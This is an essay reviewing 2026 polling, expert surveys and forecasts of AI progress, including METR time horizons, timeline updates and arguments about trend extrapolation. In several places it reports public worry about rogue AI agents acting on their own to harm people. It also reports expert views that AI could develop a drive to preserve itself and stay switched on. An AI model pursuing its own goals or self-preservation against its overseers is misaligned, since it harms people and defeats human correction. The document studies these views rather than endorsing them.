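Many people seem to have underestimated the speed of AI progress. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) reports that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. But the pollsters didn't ask what rate respondents had expected, so this is only weak evidence that respondents had ignored the trend.

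### The polls of autumn 2026

Several pollsters asked about AI in September and October 2026, and all found widespread concern. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, 64% said AI was developing "too fast" and 8% "too slow" (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

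Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. This figure can't be compared with YouGov's 43% from June 2025 to show a sharp rise in fear of extinction, because the questions differed. YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether it "could potentially threaten" survival, and more people can agree that they are concerned about a possible threat. Quinnipiac repeated only one question about AI's overall effect, on harm in day-to-day life, and the answers had changed little since March.

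The share saying "too fast" was 59% in a January 2026 Fox News poll, described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It was 71% in a May poll by YouGov (2026) and 64% in a September poll by AP-NORC. The three pollsters used different samples and question wording, which could easily account for the differences, so these figures don't establish that there was a surge after Mythos Preview and a decline over the summer.

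The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) poll asked 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October how large they thought several AI risks were. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it, and 33% that it would lead to human extinction.

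People would be expected to give this order if they judged risk by current capability, because AI had clearly shown by then that it could hack, while extinction is a forecast. But they would also give it if they simply thought hacking more likely than extinction, as almost anyone would. Hacking was a familiar danger long before AI could do it, so without an earlier poll that used the same list, we cannot tell how much the events of 2026 added to people's concern.

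These polls came too early to show how people reacted to some of the year's biggest demonstrations. The most recent survey in Roser's collection, which came out on 16 November, ended on 13 October. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in November. Some of the summer's incidents with AI agents also became public only in October, so they couldn't have affected earlier answers.

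### Warnings, party politics, jobs and electricity

Even a clear rise in concern in autumn 2026 would have had several possible causes. Quinnipiac ran its poll after what its release calls "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) notes that leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, that President Trump was resisting one, and that data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections. Some people may have heard about misbehaving agents from company leaders asking for regulation.

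If people take their opinions on AI from politicians, those opinions should divide along party lines. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), on a poll from 18 to 21 September, found a wide gap between the parties, as did AP-NORC and ABC. The gaps in May and June were smaller.

| Question, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
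| AI is moving too fast (May) | 77% | 68% | 9 points |
| More concerned than excited (June) | 56% | 49% | 7 points |
| Risks of AI are very serious (September) | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| AI is developing too fast (late September) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| AI is bad for society (October) | 63% | 47% | 16 points |

The two rows about speed are the easiest to compare. Democrats gave almost the same answer both times, while the figure for Republicans was 14 points lower in September. Between the two polls, AI leaders called for a slowdown and Trump opposed one. ABC News says he has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Republicans may have followed Trump. Demonstrated capability can't explain why the two parties differed, because supporters of both could see the same systems. Trump's influence would also help explain why overall concern didn't rise, if some Republicans became less worried while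 other people became more worried.

However, the two polls came from different organizations, and the parties already disagreed on some questions before the summer. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found in February and March that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, a 24-point gap. Republicans are generally more sceptical of regulation, which could explain the gap even if respondents weren't thinking about Trump or AI's abilities.

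Worry about jobs can explain some changes in opinion about AI but not others. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% between April 2025 and March 2026. The share who expected more harm than good rose slightly less, and the two increases may well be connected. But fear of losing work probably didn't cause the earlier rise in pessimism in YouGov's surveys. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% to 31%, while the share of Americans who expected AI to be bad for society rose from 34% to 47% over roughly the same period.

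Some opposition to AI has little to do with its capabilities. In a poll that RealClearPolling describes, 29% of people said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern and 24% said blackouts, compared with 21% for job losses. Someone whose bill has gone up because of a data centre might tell a pollster that AI does more harm than good without having any view on its abilities. Building more data centres would make such people more negative as AI became more capable, and the two trends would look connected.

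Pollsters could learn more from an incident that became public unexpectedly during a survey, by comparing people who answered in the days before with people who answered in the days after. Electricity prices and the job market would hardly change in that time. Pollsters would have to work quickly, because politicians and company leaders usually comment on major incidents soon after they become public.

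### Would a more capable AI change people's minds?

Some writers on AI safety forums argue that polls about today's AI are weak evidence of how people would react to much more capable AI. Most people think of AI as a chatbot that waits for instructions. An AI that had its own goals and kept pursuing them when nobody was watching might frighten them far more. Opinion could then change in a few weeks, as it did at the start of the Covid pandemic.

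Some evidence suggests that people hold their present opinions weakly. One commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that people will always answer questions about things they know nothing about, but these answers are easy to sway and don't affect how anyone votes. Someone who replied largely agrees, but takes the results as a sign that the public would be very concerned if AI became more salient.

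Android Central (2025) describes a YouGov poll for Yahoo that supports the first commenter. In it, 61% of Americans thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, and most also thought it would one day destroy humanity. Both could be true, since AI could destroy humanity without being more intelligent than people. But in YouGov's 2024 survey, 44% thought AI was likely to become more intelligent than people and another 14% thought it already was, so the majority views in the two polls seem to conflict. Many people probably just agreed with whatever statement they were given, though opinions could also have changed between the polls.

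Pew's results provide a rough test of the forum argument, because people in 2026 were judging the much more capable AI that they could only imagine in 2023. The national figure was 52% in both years, but it changed by 13 points among adults under 30 and by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Attitudes in 2023 therefore predicted the national average three years later, but were a poor guide to how attitudes would vary by age.

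A defender of the argument could reply that most people still haven't encountered the kind of AI it describes. They had at least heard of it by September 2026, when Quinnipiac asked whether they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous agents doing so. Of those surveyed, 52% were more worried about people and 33% about agents. Warnings about rogue agents had evidently not convinced most Americans that agents were the greater danger, but reading about an agent in the news is different from being harmed by one.

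The argument also depends on more capable AI being more frightening. But it would be more useful too, and in the British experiment, people who used ChatGPT became less likely to see AI as a threat. They might react differently to an agent that could do their whole job.

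## How engineers, researchers and forecasters judge AI progress

People who build AI systems or forecast their progress have a mixed record of judging by the trend, even though they see far more measurements than the public does. Most groups of experts expected AI to improve, but more slowly than it did, and several moved their forecasts earlier after an impressive year. Someone who trusted a trend line would have reason to do that only if progress had been faster than the trend.

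### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people forecast dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Some were experts in one of these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people whose forecasts in past tournaments had been unusually accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened in AI.

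| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups thought all four results unlikely. The superforecasters gave them an average probability of 9.7%, and the other group gave them 24.6%. But a single burst of progress in language models could have produced all four, so they were closer to one big surprise than four separate ones.

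These forecasters underestimated AI but overestimated progress in other young technologies, so their mistake seems to have been specific to AI rather than a general failure to anticipate fast growth. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it turned out to be.

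Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat either of two mechanical rules, one that looked only at the current level and predicted no change, and one that extended the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but even the medians didn't beat trend extrapolation. The institute attributes the rules' success partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that never happened.

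"No change" is therefore a good guess on many forecasting questions, though it must have been a bad one on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose steeply. Superforecasters earn their reputation across many subjects, and may have learned a scepticism about change that made their AI forecasts less accurate. This would explain why they did worse than the domain experts on AI, while the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

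### AI researchers before and after ChatGPT

AI researchers changed their forecasts sharply around the time ChatGPT came out. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports two surveys of people who had recently published at leading AI venues, one of 738 people in summer 2022 and one of 2,778 in October 2023. Both repeated questions from 2016 about when unaided machines would be able to do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people.

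| Survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Researchers' forecast date for tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in little more than a year. The second shift looks like a reaction to a demonstration of what AI could do. Researchers could also have changed their forecasts because they thought AI was speeding up, but there is little sign of that in their answers. In 2023, 60% said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, up from 56% in 2022.

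Their expectations for particular tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, researchers gave earlier dates for 21 and later dates for 11, with an average change of one year. They had already expected most of these tasks in about a decade, so the dates had less room to move.

The wording of the question also had a large effect on the answers. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the year by which machines would have a given chance of doing every task, and the other half for the chance that they could do so by a given year. Respondents asked for a year put an even chance 17 years away, while those asked for a chance put it 34 years away, a bigger gap than the whole change since 2022. But even 34 years was less than the 37 years in the combined forecast from 2022, so the shift was probably real.

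The survey also makes it possible to compare researchers' forecasts with a trend judgment based on their own careers. Grace and colleagues asked how much of the way to human-level performance a researcher's area had come since they started working in it. If someone has worked in an area for y years and thinks it has covered a fraction p of the distance, a steady pace leaves:

remaining years = y · (1 − p) / p

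For example, someone who has seen a third of the distance covered in ten years should expect to wait another 20. The median projection was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years in the direct forecast for every task and far from the 93 years for every occupation. The direct forecast for tasks is roughly what researchers would get by extending their own experience in a straight line. It resembles a trend judgment but leaves out the acceleration most of them had reported.

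### A panel that forecast METR's trend line

More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040. The question used a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture.

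Over those nine months, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. Meanwhile, the 50% time horizon of the best model METR had measured rose from a little over two hours to at least 16 hours. The public's average hardly changed. Superforecasters started out more sceptical than the experts, but their average rose about twice as much as the experts' did. Their most common description of AI changed from a technology of the decade in 2025 to a technology of the century in 2026.

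The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The last two rows of the table give the doubling time each forecast implies, using the middle of the year for the second row.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Even chance of an 8-hour horizon | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
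| Doubling time implied for 2026 | 7 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| Doubling time implied by the 8-hour date | 21 months | 11 months | 56 months |

Experts and superforecasters expected AI time horizons to grow in 2026 at METR's original rate, doubling every seven months. But every group's forecast for when time horizons would reach eight hours implied slower growth than that. If each group had kept its 2026 doubling time, its forecast date for eight hours would have fallen before the end of 2027.

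Exponential growth bias could explain the superforecasters' date. They expected the horizon to gain two hours in just over eight months, and at that rate it would reach eight hours in the summer of 2028. The bias doesn't explain the other two dates, since the same straight-line reasoning would have given the experts 2028 and the public 2029. Many of them must have expected progress to slow down, or doubted that models would ever be that reliable. The comparison is rough because the medians come from separate questions, and different people may have given the median answer to each.

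The public gave the latest date by far, although in several other surveys it expected AGI sooner than experts did. People can more easily take "AGI" to mean something only slightly better than ChatGPT than they can with a question about eight-hour software tasks.

On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, already longer than the public's forecast for the end of the year and just short of the other two forecasts. At the three doubling times METR has estimated, the horizon would reach eight hours between September 2026 and the end of January 2027. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved before. METR couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities but thought the model was roughly on trend.

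By December 2026, the forecasts for the end of the year were almost certainly too low, and AI may already have reached the eight-hour mark. Naam estimates 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September, based on a general index of AI capability rather than measurements on METR's tasks. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own internal work, which implies that OpenAI's estimate is about 12 minutes. But the panel was forecasting results on METR's benchmark, so OpenAI's estimate doesn't support the panel's dates.

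Experts on the panel had made a similar mistake a few months earlier. In the fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A comment on the post points out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five, and that the four leading models had already solved three between them. But none had solved more than one, and the median expert had expected it to take five years for a single model to solve five.

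The expert panel's long-range forecasts are still cautious. In the 2026 wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, with a median date of 2050 if that happened. The panel's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, so it looks easier to meet than the one used in a survey three years earlier, when AI researchers' forecast was 2047. The two surveys asked different people, but comparing them gives no sign that experts in general have adopted the dates METR's trend would suggest if read literally.

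### Forecasters who extrapolate the trend

A smaller group of forecasters use measured trends explicitly. The best known is the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and maintains a model of AI progress. Its model is complicated, but the basic idea of a forecast from time horizons fits in one line:

t* = t + d · log₂(C* / C(t))

Here t* is the date when AI reaches some milestone, and C* is the time horizon the milestone requires. METR supplies the current horizon C(t), but forecasters have to choose C* and the doubling time d themselves.

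*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that both choices changed within three months. Daniel Kokotajlo cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut it to 4.5, because METR had revised its trend and new models had kept up the fast pace. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon that he thought AI would need to replace a company's software engineers, from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. Dividing that requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months per doubling. A demonstration of capability therefore changed his forecast even though he already had a formula for the trend. His median date for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

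By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had become less comfortable with the method. They were unsure which time horizon, if any, would be enough to replace engineers. As an alternative, they extrapolated the growth of "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, and their forecast dates hardly changed. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they looked at how fast the excess over 1 doubles. Going from 1.2 to 1.4, for example, is one doubling.

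Their forecast dates changed a great deal in November, after METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, but would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that had been under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

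Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers working without AI before 2029. After the assessment, he and his colleagues all thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

This was a large change to make within five days of a report that outsiders could only partly check. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Kokotajlo and Lifland's group had received an estimate of the current rate of progress from an organization they trusted, but they hadn't seen a new system do anything. A judgment based on trends depends more on that rate than on any single feat.

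Cotra raised her forecast in March partly because of demonstrations in which agents completed software projects much longer than their measured horizons would suggest. The progress that surprised Greenblatt by being slower in 2025 was slow only compared with the fastest forecasts, since METR's doubling time had still shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to 135.

Other specialists give more weight to what models still can't do. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work in METR's November tests, according to Newsroom America. His reaction is partly a judgment of current ability, but it may also be a forecast, because companies find it harder to train models on work that can't be checked automatically.

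### Developers who thought AI had sped them up

Software developers can misjudge how much AI currently helps them in their own work. METR tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI.

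This is the opposite of algorithm aversion, in which people trust a machine too little after seeing it make errors. The developers had watched AI make mistakes on their own code and still overestimated how much time it saved. Perhaps the work felt easier, or they noticed the time AI saved on typing more than the time they spent checking and correcting its output. The study is weak evidence about developers in general because it had few participants, and they already knew their projects unusually well, which left AI less to add.

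The 2025 result is also weak evidence about current AI. By February 2026 METR had newer data on how AI accelerates developers. In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, a newer model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 had achieved in eight. The pilot compared two models rather than AI with no AI, so it doesn't directly reverse the 2025 result. But a developer who read about the slowdown in 2025 and still assumes that AI wastes time could now be underestimating how much it helps.

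Misjudging the present can also distort a forecast. One method in the AI Futures Project's November update extrapolates from developers' own reports over time of how much AI speeds them up, and Lifland and colleagues warn that these reports may be too optimistic. A constant exaggeration might not affect the estimated growth rate much, but developers may exaggerate more as the tools become more pleasant to use.

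### Expecting more and fearing less

Experts who expect more from AI don't necessarily find it more dangerous. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,110 members of the public. Each person rated 15 scenarios chosen at random from a set of 71 that ranged from AI that creates many jobs to AI that considers humans a threat. They judged how likely each scenario was within ten years, how personally risky and how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall.

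On average, experts thought the scenarios were more likely, less risky, more useful and more positive than the public did. Risk counted half as much as benefit in the public's overall judgment, but only a third as much in the experts'. An expert would therefore tend to like a scenario more than a member of the public who saw the same risks and benefits in it.

In terms of the formula for perceived risk, R = f(C(t+h)), these experts expected a larger C but had a different f. The same pattern appears in the 2026 panel. Superforecasters gave the earliest date for the eight-hour horizon and were also the most optimistic, with 69.8% expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The share was 57.5% among experts and 42.0% among the public, who gave the latest date. This is evidence against the assumption that people will worry more once they accept the trend.

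One explanation is that AI experts like AI, since people choose a field partly because they believe in it, and many benefit from its success. But this applies less to superforecasters, who make forecasts on many subjects. They may have given more thought to AI's benefits, or feel less at risk of losing their jobs.

Averages can also hide serious worries. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought AI that outperforms people at every task was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of all respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Some employees of AI companies have also publicly called for slower development.

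A good forecasting record doesn't settle who is right about the danger of AI. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Only some of those questions were about AI, and predicting a benchmark score correctly requires a view on AI capability rather than on what a very capable system would do.

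### Why experts disagree about catastrophe

Experts' disagreement about AI risk seems to depend heavily on what they think AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning and found two clusters of beliefs. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. The rest saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

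Overall, 42% of respondents agreed that AGI, which the survey defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, was "too far away to be worth worrying about". Only 27% thought that existing machine-learning methods could produce it. Someone who thinks AGI is distant and doubts that existing methods can produce it can accept that current AI is improving quickly and still dismiss the danger. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so some respondents must have thought this even though they considered AGI too distant to worry about.

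The least concerned experts were the least familiar with the ideas behind the concern. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Learning such arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may look for them. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning. Field suggests that they were thinking about future superintelligent systems rather than the failures of existing ones, which is close to the difference between judging AI by its trend and judging it by its current level.

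These results are suggestive at best. Field invited 1,090 people and about 10% replied, and those with strong opinions may have been more willing to answer. At most about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, so replacing a few of them could change the group's average answers a lot.

Experts may have the same biases as everyone else. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Davies and Roy-Stang, 2025) reviews how these biases could affect people who develop AI. One possible bias is the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge by whatever comes to mind easily. Human extinction has no precedent to bring to mind, so a development team might prepare for failures it has already seen and neglect unprecedented ones. The team might also fix a product's obvious harms before launch and feel that it has dealt with safety.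 Another possible bias is base rate neglect, in which people give too much weight to one striking success or failure and too little to how often similar projects succeed.

Both biases would push experts towards judging AI by vivid examples, as Kokotajlo partly did with Claude Opus 4.6. But Davies and Roy-Stang draw on research about people in general and report no new data on developers. They propose studies to test whether the biases work as predicted in the AI field, and suggest some remedies in the meantime. For instance, a company could require a team to write down several possible risks before choosing which to work on, so that it doesn't consider only the first danger someone thinks of.

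## When it is reasonable to distrust a trend line

Someone who waits to see what AI can do before worrying about it isn't necessarily biased. Trends do stop, and benchmark scores can rise while the ability people care about stays the same. Forecasters have also overestimated other technologies, as those in the 2022 tournament did with green hydrogen. A person who can't check a forecast may be sensible to ignore it until they see some sign of what it predicts.

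### Exponential growth always ends

An epidemic slows down when it runs out of people to infect, and AI progress must eventually hit some limit too, such as the money available for data centres. A logistic curve describes growth of this kind:

C(t) = M / (1 + (M/C₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/d))

Two logistic curves can start at 1 with the same early doubling time but have ceilings of 100 and 10,000. After three doubling times, they have reached 7.5 and 8.0. After ten, they have reached 91 and 929. Early measurements can hardly distinguish them, especially when the measurements are as imprecise as METR's, whose confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

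*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) found that logistic curves often fit past data closely but forecast badly. They forecast well only when the data already cover both sides of the inflection point, where absolute gains start to shrink.

Hammond's example of exponential blindness was the University of Pennsylvania preprint *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026). It fitted a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve matched those results more closely than METR's exponential did, and its inflection point was 6 June 2025. A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's estimated time horizons for leading models released around then were between one and a half and two hours, so the implied ceiling was only three to four hours. Three months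 after the preprint, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but that had raised its estimate for GPT-5, for example, by only 55%.

Ge and colleagues also make a better argument in the preprint. They suggest that AI's ability is the product of several technologies, such as the basic language model and the training in step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in 2024. Each technology follows its own S-curve, and progress looks exponential as long as a new one takes off when an old one flattens. On this view, the trend depends on further breakthroughs, which nobody can guarantee. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were.

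Any date for when a trend will flatten is also a forecast, and people have often set it too early. Scott Alexander collects examples in his May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. Forecasters predicted year after year that solar power's growth was about to level off, and the United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would steady. These are famous mistakes rather than a random sample, so they don't show how often such predictions fail. Alexander also cites a real plateau, the airspeed record, which has stood at about 3,500 kilometres an hour since engineers ran out of engine improvements that anyone would pay for.

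Alexander recommends Lindy's law for people who know nothing about what drives a trend. This rule of thumb says that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. In one version, a trend that is *a* years old has a probability of *a*/(*a* + *s*) of lasting another *s* years. If AI's rapid progress began in 2019, it has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of continuing for two more years and a 58% chance of continuing for five. The rule is crude because it always treats today as the halfway point, and a known limit is a better guide. Still, it helps distinguish the claim that the trend will end one day, which is certain, from the claim that it will end within two years, which has a probability of 22% under this rule. Only the second claim matters for a decision that covers the next two years. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *All exponentials are eventually s curves* similarly argues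 that the curve may bend too late to matter for a particular purpose.

### What a benchmark leaves out

A trend in AI capability can also continue without changing society as quickly as people expect. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025 and written by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for this. "Normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. A new AI method has to become a product, and people then have to reorganise their work around it. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electric power, because owners first had to redesign the buildings.

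Benchmarks measure progress in methods. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, and lawyers also prepare filings that have no single correct answer. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to score, the less it usually resembles professional work. They also describe Epic's sepsis detection tool, which seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the test data partly revealed the answer.

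Self-driving cars are an example of how long the gap between ability and reliability can last. They improved through a feedback loop, in which better technology let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in a few hours. The cars took more than two decades because mistakes on a real road can kill people. Anyone who extrapolated from the early progress in easy conditions would have expected driverless cars far too soon, but so would anyone who had watched one drive well on a quiet road. The delay is therefore as much a reason to distrust demonstrations as it is to distrust trend lines.

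The time horizon trend has a similar weakness as evidence about work outside software, such as nursing. Fithian doesn't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, but points out that the measure is useful only where the time a task takes people predicts whether AI will succeed. It does so well for METR's software tasks, but METR found only a weak relationship for tasks that involve understanding videos, and other researchers found the same across a broad range of paid work. The relationship may also change for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest in METR's set.

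Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so their argument isn't a level judgment. Their disagreement is about f in R = f(C(t+h)), which is how future capability translates into risk. They expect people to decide how much power AI gets and to demand that it be proven on less important work first. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warns that readers who came to share their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood the argument.

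Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to this view in 2026, with a condition. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it, and he rejects the label of AI sceptic. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an August essay called "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", based on two case studies. In October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), Narayanan discussed the argument that earlier revolutionary technologies offer a road map for dealing with AI.

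The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replied that AI would start improving itself in this way within two to ten years, and that the results would overturn any list of things AI can't do. METR's November estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past gives that reply some support, but a company can double its speed once without entering a loop that keeps accelerating.

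The argument about slow adoption is weakest for deliberate misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. Progress on a hacking benchmark may therefore lead to real danger much sooner than progress on a law exam changes the legal profession.

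### How much a new release should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine doubts about a trend with new evidence:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks a trend is equally likely to be continuing or to have stalled. If it is continuing, the next leading model has a 75% chance of landing on the trend line. If it has stalled, the chance is 25%, because a noisy measurement or a last burst of progress could still put a model there. An on-trend release is therefore three times as likely if the trend is continuing (a likelihood ratio of 3). One such release raises the odds that the trend is continuing from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. A second raises them to 9:1, or 90%.

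The table shows how the result depends on the likelihood ratio and the starting point.

| Starting probability that the trend continues | Likelihood ratio | After one on-trend release | After two | After five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3 | 75% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 60% | 69% | 88% |
| 50% | 1.1 | 52% | 55% | 62% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 3 | 25% | 50% | 96% |

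There are good reasons to use a ratio below 3. METR's confidence intervals are wide, and companies may train their models on tasks similar to those in the benchmark. Releases also aren't independent. Hammond's refutation of the preprint relied on two models that came out on the same day and were probably built with similar methods. If observers learned nothing from the second that they hadn't learned from the first, the probability should have stayed at 75%.

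The person in the last row is cautious. They start at nine to one against the trend, but after five on-trend releases they are almost as confident as anyone else. Someone who stays at 10% through all five either thinks a stalled trend would produce on-trend models just as often as a continuing one, or had ruled out continued progress from the start, and neither is caution in this sense. One way to tell the two people apart is to ask what the next model would have to do to change their mind. Believers in the trend should be able to answer too. With the chances above, a model that falls short of the line divides the odds by three, which cancels the effect of one on-trend release.

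The same arithmetic supports some distrust of forecasts from AI companies. Suppose a company would predict rapid progress 90% of the time if it were coming and 80% of the time if it weren't, because the prediction attracts investors either way. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.125, so a listener who thought rapid progress was 50% likely should raise that to about 53%. It is reasonable to give such a forecast little weight, but there is much less reason to ignore tests by outsiders.

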